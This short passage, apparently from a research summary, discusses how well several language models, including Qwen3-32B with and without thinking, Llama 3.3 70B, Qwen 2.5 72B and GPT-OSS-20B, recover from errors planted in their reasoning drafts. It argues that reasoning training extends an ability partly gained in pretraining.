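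Later work on reasoning makes the word "innate" less useful. Qwen3-32B corrected few planted errors with thinking off and most of them with thinking on, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from many errors without special reasoning training. Reasoning training seems to make models use and extend an ability they had partly gained in pretraining. It doesn't make them recognise every error, and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, still lost much of its accuracy when given a wrong draft to read.
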